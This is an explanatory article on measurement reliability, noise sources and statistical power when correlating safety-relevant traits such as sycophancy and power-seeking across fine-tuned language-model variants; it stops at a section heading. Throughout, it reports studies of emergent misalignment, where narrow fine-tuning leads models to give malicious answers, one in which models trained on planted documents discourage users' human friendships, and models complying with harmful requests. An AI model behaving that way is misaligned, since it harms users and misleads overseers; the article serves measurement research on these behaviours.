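# Measurement reliability, attenuation and statistical power in correlations between AI traits

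## What does a correlation between two traits across model variants measure?

In research on language models, a trait correlation measures how closely two behaviours rise and fall together across a set of related models. The behaviours are usually relevant to safety, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or power-seeking. To estimate the correlation, researchers train many versions of a model, test each version for both behaviours, and check whether the versions that score high on one also score high on the other. Psychologists have correlated people's test scores in the same way for over a century. They learned early that test scores contain error, that random error weakens the correlations between scores, and that small samples can produce correlations by chance. All of this also applies to models. One large difference is that researchers create the models they test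 to their own specifications.

### Variants and trait scores

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a smaller dataset, often a set of questions paired with the kind of answer the trainer wants. A variant is the model that one fine-tuning run produces from a base model, which here means whatever model the run started from. Changing the dataset, learning rate or random seed yields a different variant.

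A trait score summarises how strongly a variant shows a behaviour. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, used a very simple procedure. They wrote ten questions per behaviour with the help of a language model, sampled ten answers to each question, and had a second language model, the judge, decide whether each of the 100 answers showed the behaviour. The score is the percentage that did. Repeated sampling matters because a model's word choice is normally partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

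Larger studies use more elaborate measures. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) used a trait battery, the set of tests that every model takes, covering 24 traits with at least 100 test questions each. A judge first decided whether each answer gave any evidence about the trait, then rated the answers that did from 0 to 100. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight behaviours with 3,202 items (test prompts or scenarios) and two judges. An answer counted as misaligned when its rating fell below 30 out of 100. Each variant's score was its change from the base model, scaled by how much room the base model had left to get worse.

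Emergent misalignment led researchers to ask whether traits change together. Jan Betley and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on correct answers in the same fields did not produce it. Training on one narrow fault therefore changed many untrained behaviours. This looks like the effect of a single disposition, but the behaviours do not always change together. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of variants that had identical misalignment rates on a standard set of eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, at least one of eight measured behaviours differed by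 more than 0.20 on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable change.

### The correlation coefficient

The correlation coefficient, r, is the usual measure of how two traits vary together. It runs from −1 (one trait falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise in exact proportion). The table gives invented scores for five variants.

| Variant | Sycophancy | Power-seeking | Sycophancy minus its mean (40) | Power-seeking minus its mean (20) | Product |
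|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 20 | 10 | −20 | −10 | 200 |
| V2 | 30 | 25 | −10 | 5 | −50 |
| V3 | 40 | 15 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| V4 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| V5 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The products sum to 250. A product is positive when a variant lies on the same side of both means, so a large positive sum means that variants high on one trait tend to be high on the other. To remove the units, we divide the sum by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations (1,000 for sycophancy and 250 for power-seeking), which gives r = 250 / √(1,000 × 250) = 0.50. Many papers report Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which applies the same calculation to the variants' ranks.

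A correlation across five variants is very weak evidence about any wider set of models. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 per cent of many repetitions of the study. For r = 0.50 and five variants, the standard approximation gives an interval from about −0.68 to 0.96. A false positive is the apparent detection of a correlation that does not exist, and researchers conventionally accept a 5 per cent risk of this in each test. Power is the probability of detecting a correlation of a given size when it does exist. With that 5 per cent risk, a study of five variants would detect a true correlation of 0.50 roughly one time in eight.

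### Which population?

An interval of this kind assumes that the variants are a fair sample from some population. A psychologist studies a population that already exists, but a researcher who fine-tunes models creates one by choosing the datasets, base models and training method. Suppose the table gains a sixth variant, trained on broadly malicious data, that scores 90 on sycophancy and 80 on power-seeking. The correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.87, though the first five models haven't changed.

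Hunter and colleagues' analysis of trait clusters uses an explicitly defined but rather unusual population. For each base model, it includes all 73 to 89 versions that the researchers had successfully pushed towards or away from one trait. Some came from fine-tuning on example answers and some from reinforcement learning, with the judge's rating as the reward. Others were not strictly variants, since the researchers had changed only the prompt. The mixture matters because the methods have different side effects. Spillover, the change in one trait that comes from training towards another, correlated at 0.71 between base models when both were fine-tuned on example answers, but only at 0.42 between that method and reinforcement learning.

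Hahm and colleagues show that a model's training history can determine whether two traits vary together. They first trained models on documents about a fictitious character, Ducky, who explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. The documents alone produced neither behaviour. After further fine-tuning on duck-style science answers, the models also discouraged friendships, while a model given the same fine-tuning without the documents learned only the duck style. Across three such characters and two base models, the behaviour left out of the fine-tuning appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers. Among variants of the model that never saw the documents, there would be no correlation to compute, because one of the two traits never varies. The researchers created the link deliberately, so the experiment shows that such dependence can happen but not how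 common it is in ordinary models.

Evidence from a broader set of variants is messier. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models on each of thirteen datasets, and for each dataset they correlated the change in every behaviour with the average change over all the behaviours. For deception, the correlation ranges from −0.19 after training on insecure code to 0.90 after training on incorrect science. Most of this spread could be chance, because each correlation comes from only eight models, and thirteen samples of eight from a single population with a true correlation around 0.6 would scatter almost as widely. The spread therefore doesn't prove that deception belongs to general misalignment after some kinds of training and not others. Chance is less likely to explain the results for dangerous content, where four datasets give correlations of 0.88 or more and the other nine lie between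 0.33 and 0.57.

### True scores and reliability

So far the scores have counted as exact. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats each observed score X as the sum of two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score, the average that a variant would obtain over endless repetitions of the test with fresh answers and fresh items of the same kind. E is the error in this one administration. It averages zero over repetitions and has no correlation with T, so the variances add: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is the share of the observed variance that reflects true differences:

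reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

The observed variance in the table is 250 for sycophancy and 62.5 for power-seeking. Suppose the error variance is 50 for both tests. Sycophancy then has a reliability of 200/250, or 0.80, and power-seeking has a reliability of 12.5/62.5, or 0.20. The two tests are equally precise, but these five variants differ much less in power-seeking, so most of its observed variance is error. Adding the malicious sixth variant raises the observed variance of power-seeking to 650 and its reliability to 0.92. Reliability therefore depends on the population as well as the test, and a figure from one collection of variants may not hold for another.

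A true score in this sense can still be wrong. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical model answers under different judges and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. If a stricter judge adds the same amount to every variant's score, the correlation does not change, because r depends only on distances from the mean. If the judge is harsher on some variants than on others, and in the same way each time, the distortion becomes part of T and no reliability figure will reveal it.

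### Individual models and training recipes

What counts as a true difference also depends on the question, and trait correlations are used to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. An auditor examining a sycophantic model wants to know whether models high on sycophancy also tend to be high on power-seeking. A developer planning a fine-tuning run wants to know whether recipes (combinations of dataset, base model and settings) that raise sycophancy also raise power-seeking.

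The questions can have different answers because one recipe does not always give the same model. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the random seed mainly sets the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters that training initialises. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction between the "artifact", the particular model that someone tested, and the "procedure" that created it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, with different seeds, and took the average over seeds as the natural summary of the procedure. Their copies differed in pretraining, but the reasoning applies equally to fine-tuning.

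The two answers can differ even with perfect measurement. Take three recipes that average 30, 40 and 50 on both trait A and trait B. Each recipe has two runs. One scores 5 points above the recipe's average on A and 5 below on B, and the other does the reverse. The recipe averages correlate perfectly, but the six individual models correlate at 0.45, and the two runs within any single recipe correlate at −1. A developer can rely on the correlation between recipe averages, but the auditor, who has one finished model and does not know its recipe, needs the correlation across individual models.

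In the notation of the true-score model, a variant's true score splits into R, the average of its recipe over all seeds, and S, this run's departure from that average:

X = R + S + E

For the auditor, S is part of what the test should measure, because the audited model really does have that level of the trait. The developer will train again with a new seed, so S is noise for that purpose. If the variances were, for illustration, 60 for R, 20 for S and 20 for E, the same scores would have a reliability of (60 + 20)/100 = 0.80 as measures of individual models and 60/100 = 0.60 as measures of recipes. More test prompts and more sampled answers can shrink E, which would raise the auditor's reliability towards 1 but the developer's only towards 60/80 = 0.75. Raising the developer's reliability further requires more training runs. Averaging three seeds per recipe gives 60/(60 + 40/3), or about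 0.82, if the errors of the three runs are independent, which is somewhat optimistic when all three answer the same items.

So the auditor needs many different models and a good test of each, but only one run per recipe. The developer needs many recipes with several runs of each, and the unit of analysis is then the recipe, so all the runs of one recipe count as a single observation. Published confidence intervals often suit only the auditor. For example, Domingues and colleagues report an average shift of 0.565, with an interval from 0.560 to 0.569, for Ministral-3-14B, the base model that fine-tuning shifted most in their study. They computed the interval by resampling test items, and they note that it leaves out variation across training seeds. It therefore applies only to the thirteen variants they trained, and the average shift in a second set trained from the same recipes could fall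 well outside it.

Pooling variants from many recipes also mixes two sources of correlation: traits moving together within a dataset, and differences in which behaviours each dataset affects. To remove the second, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before correlating traits across their 104 variants. The remaining variation is among eight base models given the same training data. A positive correlation there may mean that some base models are easier to shift on every trait, or that individual runs vary in how far they shift the model. One seed per combination is not enough to separate these explanations. Hunter and colleagues also used one seed per combination, and their only repeats were three fine-tunes of each base model on neutral data meant to elicit no particular trait. Wang and colleagues trained three seeds on each dataset but scored the variants on a single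 overall measure of misalignment, not on separate traits.

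## Which sources of noise enter a model's trait score?

The error E in a trait score comes from several steps of the test, and repeating a step reduces only the error from that step. For example, sampling more answers to the same ten questions averages out the randomness in the answers, but ten different questions might still give a different score.

Suppose researchers train each recipe r times and test every resulting variant on the same n items. They use w wordings of the surrounding prompt, sample k answers per item, and collect m judgements per answer from a panel of j judges. The variance of the recipes' mean scores is then approximately

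Var(score) = Var(R) + Var(S)/r + Var(V×I)/n + Var(V×W)/w + Var(V×J)/j + Var(G)/(r·n·k) + Var(M)/(r·n·k·m)

Var(R) is the true variance between recipes. The other terms are as follows.

| Term | Source | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Var(S) | Runs of one recipe differ (seed variance) | Training runs |
| Var(V×I) | Some items suit some variants more than others (item noise) | Items |
| Var(V×W) | Variants react differently to a wording | Wordings |
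| Var(V×J) | A judge is harsher on some variants than on others | Judges |
| Var(G) | One model answers the same item differently each time (generation noise) | Answers |
| Var(M) | One judge rates the same answer differently each time | Judgements |

The formula comes from generalizability theory, the branch of psychometrics that splits measurement error by source. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used a similar formula to analyse 350,000 judgements of AI systems. The version above leaves out higher-order interactions, such as a judge's dislike of one variant's answers to one item. With several runs per recipe, the three interaction terms also shrink somewhat, because the interactions differ between runs. An auditor with one finished model has r = 1 and counts Var(S) as true variance.

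Item difficulty has no noise term of its own because it cancels when variants answer the same items. Suppose variant A flatters the user in 10 per cent of its answers to one question and 50 per cent of its answers to another, while variant B does so in 20 and 60 per cent. The second question draws out far more sycophancy, but B leads by 10 points on both, so the choice of question does not affect the gap. If B had scored 20 and 30 per cent, it would have led on the first question and trailed on the second. Only this kind of change in the gap, called the variant-by-item interaction, adds noise to a comparison of variants. The effect of a wording that raises every score equally, or of a judge who is equally harsh on every variant, also cancels. These effects do not cancel if different variants face different items, wordings or judges.

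### Generation noise and sampling temperature

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler picks one according to a temperature setting. At temperature 1 the sampler follows the model's probabilities exactly, and at lower temperatures it favours the likelier tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding.

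The resulting noise is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no trait. If variants' true rates of sycophancy average 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and every answer is an independent draw with the variant's own probability p, then a single answer has variance p(1 − p). This averages 0.1575 over the variants, or 1,575 in squared percentage points. The variance of the true rates is 5² = 25. With N answers per variant, the noise variance falls to 1,575/N, so reliability is 25 / (25 + 1,575/N).

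| Answers per variant | Standard deviation of the error (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.9 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.86 |

Hahm and colleagues used 100 answers per behaviour, which was enough for effects as large as theirs. Among variants as similar as these, 39 per cent of the observed variance would be noise with that many answers.

Rarer traits need far more answers. If the true rates average 2 per cent with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the same spread relative to the mean, 400 answers give a reliability of 0.34. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that safety tests often sample a single answer per prompt, and argues that even the hundreds some studies collect are probably too few to show how prone a model is to misbehave. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would not appear in a batch of 100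 answers about nine times in ten.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a single answer depends on random sampling. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer's label matched the majority label across the five seeds 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0, 92.8 per cent at 0.7 and 90.3 per cent at 1.0. The true agreement is probably a little lower, because the single answer was one of the five.

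A disagreement rate of one in ten matters a great deal when judging a single prompt, but much less for a trait score, because errors on different prompts partly cancel. At that rate, generation noise adds a standard deviation of at most about 1 percentage point to a refusal rate over 876 prompts. Over ten prompts with one answer each, it could add almost 10 percentage points. The noise also depends on the trait. In Larsen's data, verdicts were unstable for 89 per cent of the copyright requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests, so a test full of borderline items will be much noisier than one full of clear cases.

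Setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) removes nearly all generation noise, but the score then no longer measures how often the model shows the trait. Suppose that variant A begins its answer to a question with flattery 10 per cent of the time and variant B 40 per cent, and that the opening determines the rest of the answer. Sampled answers show a gap of 30 points. Under greedy decoding both variants give the unflattering answer and the gap disappears, while a variant that opens with flattery 60 per cent of the time would score 100. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that greedy decoding hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

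Greedy decoding doesn't reduce the total variance of a yes-or-no score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits this total into prediction variance, from different answers to the same question, and data variance, from the choice of questions. For a given average rate p, the two add up to p(1 − p), so when greedy decoding removes the prediction variance, the data variance grows by the same amount. Some of this increase is difficulty shared across models, which cancels when they are compared on the same questions. The rest is item noise, which can no longer be reduced by asking the same question again.

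How much temperature changes a score depends on the trait. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) took prompts that models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and found that only 0.72 to 1.40 per cent of answers sampled at temperature 2.0 were harmful. That is a small risk for a model that should refuse harmful requests, but a change of that size could matter in studies of emergent misalignment, where the whole effect is sometimes no larger than 2 per cent. High temperatures can also distort scores. In Larsen's study, the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0 per cent, perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to be helpful.

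Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output either. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a calculation done in the same order gives the same result every time, so rounding alone does not explain the variation. The order changes because servers process requests in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes, and the answers can diverge from that token on.

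In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five runs at temperature 0 for 73.4 per cent of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6 per cent. Most of the differences did not alter the verdict, but longer answers have more chances to diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, at a batch size of 32 and 16-bit precision, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 12.6 points for one reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length. The standard deviation was 0 and 1.9 points for two ordinary chat models.

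### Item noise

The binomial calculation above left out differences between items. To include them, suppose a single answer has a variance of 1,575 points, with 375 from shared item difficulty, 200 from variant-by-item interaction and 1,000 from generation. The shared difficulty cancels, so the error variance is 200/n + 1,000/(n·k).

| Design | Item noise | Generation noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
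| 10 items, 10 answers each | 20 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 10 items, unlimited answers | 20 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 100 items, 1 answer each | 2 | 10 | 0.68 |

With these invented variance components, one answer to each of a hundred questions gives a better score than any number of answers to ten questions. The simple binomial figure of 0.61 is too pessimistic for the hundred-question test, because it counts question difficulty shared by all models as noise, and too optimistic for the ten-question test. Messing found the same pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times wasted two-thirds of the calls, and the error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as with a design that used those calls for more questions and wordings.

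Tests for emergent misalignment are particularly prone to item noise because they often use few questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. In Nadaf's own tests, one fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of prompts, and the rate per group ranged from zero to nearly half. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also describes the effect as uneven across questions. Because answers to the same prompt resemble each other, Nadaf treats each prompt, rather than each answer, as an independent observation.

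If one model's scores vary across questions, the cause could still be differences in difficulty that all models share, which would not harm a correlation. Better evidence of an interaction between model and question comes from Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*. Cundy repeated the insecure-code experiment at 18 ranks of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full model. The rank controls how many parameters are added. On average, misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, but most of the effect came from two questions, one asking for the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Other questions, such as those on gender roles, followed different patterns as the rank rose. A test with different questions could therefore have ordered the same models differently.

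How broadly researchers define a trait determines what counts as item noise. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a 2026 analysis of five models on four safety benchmarks, found that the interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59 per cent of the random variance. Researchers who want one overall safety score must treat that interaction as noise, but if they are studying whether sycophancy correlates with other safety traits, a model's tendency to do well on one benchmark and badly on another is part of what they want to measure. The 59 per cent estimate is very rough because it comes from only five models.

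### Prompt wording

The same question can be asked through many templates, which differ in system prompt, format and introductory sentences. If model variants react differently to a template, their ranking will change when researchers switch to another. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used 36 templates and found that the model-by-template interaction had 13.4 times the variance of the model-by-item interaction. Unlimited items would have raised reliability only from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited templates would have raised it to 0.54. These scores came from probes, which estimate a property from a model's internal activations, and scores based on judged answers may well be steadier.

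Messing, by contrast, attributes less than 0.5 per cent of the variance on a safety benchmark to wording. This figure covers only the average effect of each wording. The analysis varied the wording of the judge's instructions but used a fixed set of model answers, so it could not measure how variants differ in their reactions to the test prompt.

On MMLU, where the wording did reach the tested models, four versions of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran until the length limit cut them off. Scoring those as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from about 3 to 70 per cent. Small changes of phrasing may matter little, but a change in what the prompt asks for can account for most of the variance in scores. A fine-tuned variant that has picked up a habit such as answering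 in code may fail a format that other variants of the same model handle easily.

### The judge

Judges score inconsistently from one call to the next, and they also disagree with each other. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured both in a pre-registered audit. Twelve judge models scored 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each at temperature 0.7. Differences between repeated scores accounted for 7.8 per cent of the total variance. Sunkavalli then had a sample scored again at temperature 0 and found that the temperature setting had caused between 38 and 100 per cent of this repeat variance, depending on the judge. The average scores moved by no more than 9 points on a scale of 1,000. Temperature 0 is therefore a much safer choice for the judge than for the model under test.

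Repeated calls do not remove stable differences between judges. In the same audit, differences in how judges reacted to particular essays made up 14.3 per cent of the variance, nearly twice the share of repeat noise. Differences in overall severity made up another 16.7 per cent, and the most lenient and the harshest judge were 219 points apart on average. Severity cancels out only if the same version of one judge scores every variant. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judge models and found that the average score shifted by 19 to 133 points. If a provider updated the judge halfway through a study, the variants scored later would appear to differ from the earlier ones on every trait.

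Even the noise from repeated calls to a judge depends on which model's answers are being judged. Larsen's judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged identical answers inconsistently in 0.44 per cent of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61 per cent of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. Stored responses can also hide this noise entirely. In Anand's study, the service that relayed calls to the judges initially returned a stored copy of the first response in 99.8 per cent of repeated measurements, so the judges looked perfectly consistent.

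Messing broke down the error in language-model pipelines and found that judges were by far the largest source on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three judges rated 141 answers from four models. Differences between the judges' average scores made up 43.8 per cent of the variance of the overall safety score, and their disagreements over particular items made up another 16.7 per cent. Variation between items within a hazard category contributed 20.8 per cent, and repeated calls less than 0.5 per cent. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost.

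However, these percentages describe the uncertainty in a single overall rate, so they don't apply to a correlation between variants. Most of the 43.8 per cent would cancel, because it reflects judges who are strict or lenient with every variant. Var(V×J) is the term that would distort the correlation, but Messing notes that the framework does not currently capture interactions between judges and tested models.

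Anand measured that interaction, but for the general quality of answers rather than for safety traits. Adding items shrinks every error term except Var(V×J)/j, so the reliability of a study with one judge cannot exceed Var(T)/(Var(T) + Var(V×J)). On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this maximum was 0.60 across nine judges, including one that Anand chose for its weakness, and 0.80 across the six current judges. Among ten frontier models, which are closer in quality, differences between systems accounted for only 2 to 4 per cent of the score variance on three of the four question sets. Variants of one base model may be even closer, unless their training data are extreme.

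Improving the judging procedure can help more than adding judges. When the judges compared two answers side by side instead of rating each alone, the ceiling rose to 0.986, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

### Seed variance

Seed variance is the only source of noise that arises when researchers train a variant rather than when they test it. Extra prompts don't reduce it because they test the same parameters again, so the formula divides Var(S) only by the number of training runs.

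Suppose runs of one recipe differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, and measuring a run with 400 answers adds a standard error of 2 points, as in the binomial example. A single run then estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.6 points. Collecting 40,000 answers from that run would lower the standard error only to 3.0. Training the recipe three times and averaging the scores from 400 answers per run would lower it to 2.1, with about a thirtieth as many answers.

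Published intervals often leave out variation between training runs. Nadaf studied emergent misalignment using a persona subspace, a small set of directions along which a model's internal activations differ between reckless and careful speakers. When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. The 27.7 per cent figure pools three seeds, but its 95 per cent interval, from 21.3 to 34.6, comes from resampling groups of test prompts, so it does not measure how much another training run would differ. Domingues and colleagues' interval has the same limitation.

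An estimate of seed variance from a few runs is rough. With three seeds, the number Cundy used at each LoRA rank, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to more than six times it. Cundy calls the results "quite noisy", and the 54 runs support a general trend better than a comparison between neighbouring ranks.

Repeating a training recipe with different seeds also cannot show whether a result depends on an accidental feature of the recipe. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice and tested it on eight questions, with 50 answers to each. They reproduced emergent misalignment. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than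 the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, returning to the risky advice made the model misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that an unnoticed feature of the data can determine whether the effect returns. They used one base model and report no variation between training seeds, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the contrast. More seeds would have helped settle that, but would not have revealed the difference in length, because it was the same in every run on the original data.

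## How is the reliability of a trait score estimated when the test-takers are models?

Nobody can observe a true score, so the standard way to estimate reliability is to measure every variant twice. Suppose the two scores are X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂, with independent errors of equal variance. The errors add nothing to the covariance between the scores, which therefore equals Var(T), so

correlation(X₁, X₂) = Var(T) / Var(X) = reliability

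The correlation between two such measurements across a set of variants estimates the reliability of either one. Whatever changes between the two measurements adds to the error, while T includes everything that stays the same, even a judge's lasting harshness towards some variants. Common reliability coefficients differ mainly in which part of the test researchers repeat.

### Split-half reliability and the Spearman-Brown formula

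The easiest way to get a second measurement is to split the test into two halves, such as the odd-numbered and even-numbered items. Researchers score each variant on both halves and correlate the scores across variants. This correlation estimates the reliability of a test half as long, so it needs an upward correction.

The correction follows from how variances add. If a test grows to n times its length, the true part of each variant's total grows n-fold and its variance grows by n². Independent errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only by n. If ρ is the reliability of the original test, then

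reliability of the new test = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. With n = 2, it converts the correlation between halves into the reliability of the whole test, so a correlation of 0.25 between halves gives a reliability of 0.40.

Rearranging the formula gives the length needed for a target reliability:

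n = target × (1 − ρ) / (ρ × (1 − target))

Raising reliability from 0.4 to 0.8 takes (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.2) = 6 times as many items. A ten-question test with a reliability of 0.4 would need 60 questions to reach 0.8 and 135 to reach 0.9.

The extra length has to come from new items. In the earlier example of item noise, going from ten questions to sixty, with ten answers each, would raise reliability from 0.45 to 0.83, as the formula predicts. Collecting the same 600 answers on the original ten questions would raise it to only 0.54. Paraphrases of existing questions also help less than the formula predicts, because a model variant that responds unusually to one version will probably respond unusually to the other. If the two versions fall in different halves, the split-half estimate will also be too high.

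Split-half reliability counts item noise and generation noise as error. It does not count seed variance, because both halves test the same trained model, or any variant-specific effect of the judge or prompt template that shifts both halves alike.

### Cronbach's alpha

A test can be halved in many ways, and each gives a slightly different answer. Cronbach's alpha is in effect the average over all of them. For k items,

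α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

All variances are calculated across variants. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. If variants that score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the total varies more and alpha rises. Ten items with a variance of 100 each and a covariance of 25 between every pair give a total variance of 3,250, so α = 10/9 × (1 − 1,000/3,250) = 0.77. Alpha captures and misses the same sources of noise as split-half reliability.

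A long test can have a high alpha even if its items have little in common. A hundred items with an average inter-item correlation of 0.05 have an alpha of 0.84. The total score is then fairly repeatable, but the items may measure several different behaviours. Response bias can also inflate alpha.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports some of the highest reliability values for language models. Contreras asked 25 models from 17 developers to rate how well 240 statements described their typical behaviour. Each model rated each statement 30 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation. Contreras used factor analysis, which groups items by their correlations, to choose 100 statements for five scales, including verbosity and guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse). Alpha ranged from 0.930 to 0.974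 and corrected split-half reliability from 0.927 to 0.995. On every scale, scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or higher with scores from the last 15.

Contreras warns that this last figure measures how consistently the same 25 models answer, not whether the five scales would hold for a new sample of models. Alpha has a related weakness, because Contreras chose the statements based on how they correlated across these models. Alpha hardly changed on runs not used in the selection, so random variation in the answers did not inflate it. But the same 25 models produced both sets of runs, so this check cannot rule out inflation from a pattern peculiar to those models.

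The study also gave the models 60 multiple-choice scenarios about the same candidate traits. The models' scores on these scenarios were unrelated to their self-ratings, with an average correlation of −0.07. The high alphas therefore apply only to self-ratings of this kind. They also do not show that the self-ratings describe behaviour, because the self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' actual answers.

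Those human ratings were much less reliable. Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves, correlated the halves across models, and obtained corrected reliabilities from 0.31 to 0.62. These estimates are probably too high. Each answer had about three ratings, so both halves often contained ratings of the same answer, and an unrepresentative answer would have affected both. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising reliability from 0.31 to 0.80 would take about nine times as many ratings, or roughly 330 per model instead of the median of 37.

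### Retesting and the intraclass correlation

In a retest, researchers give the same items to the same variants again and correlate the two sets of scores. Unlike a person's mood and memory, a model's parameters do not change between tests, so a retest in a fresh conversation captures generation noise, along with the judge's inconsistency if the judge scores new answers each time. It misses item noise because the items are the same. Under greedy decoding, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the questions are poor.

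The intraclass correlation (ICC) extends the idea to any number of repeats. Researchers arrange the scores in a table with one row per variant and one column per repeat. The row mean square, MS_R, is the number of repeats k times the variance of the row averages. The error mean square, MS_E, measures the scatter that remains after removing the row and column averages. The version known as ICC(3,1) is

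ICC(3,1) = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) × MS_E)

This formula estimates the reliability of a single repeat. The reliability of the average of all k repeats is (MS_R − MS_E) / MS_R. If the columns are items instead of repeats, this second formula equals Cronbach's alpha. The kind of noise an ICC accounts for therefore depends on what the columns are.

ICC(3,1) measures consistency, so it ignores a shift that affects every variant equally. Suppose one judge scores five variants at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and another judge scores each of them 10 points higher. The consistency ICC is 1, while an ICC for absolute agreement, which counts the shift as error, is 0.83. Consistency is enough for correlating traits, as long as the same judge scores all the variants.

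The choice of rows is just as important. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, with 157 items in total, five times in Chinese and five times in English. Retest correlations and ICCs were high for most models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 was less so. But the study calculated these item-level figures separately for each model, with the questionnaire items as rows, so a high value means that the model repeatedly agrees and disagrees with the same statements. Two models with identical patterns of answers could both have an ICC near 1, even though their test scores would not distinguish them.

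The ICCs also exclude any item that a model failed to answer in even one of the five runs. About 13 per cent of item administrations produced no valid answer within five attempts. Items that a model answers only sometimes may well be the least stable.

Shao and colleagues have better evidence that the models differ from one another. They trained classifiers on four of the five runs and tested whether they could identify which model had produced each set of answers in the fifth. Accuracy was 81 to 83 per cent, against 11 per cent for guessing. It was still 78 per cent when the classifiers were trained in English and tested in Chinese, and 73 per cent in the other direction. A full profile of answers can therefore identify a model, but a single trait score uses far less information and may rank the same models poorly.

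The same caution applies to ICCs for judges. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 score 100 text completions three times at temperature 0 and obtained an ICC of 0.977. Haiku's agreement with another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was only 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Both figures were calculated across completions, so neither measures the reliability of a variant's average score.

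### The generalizability coefficient

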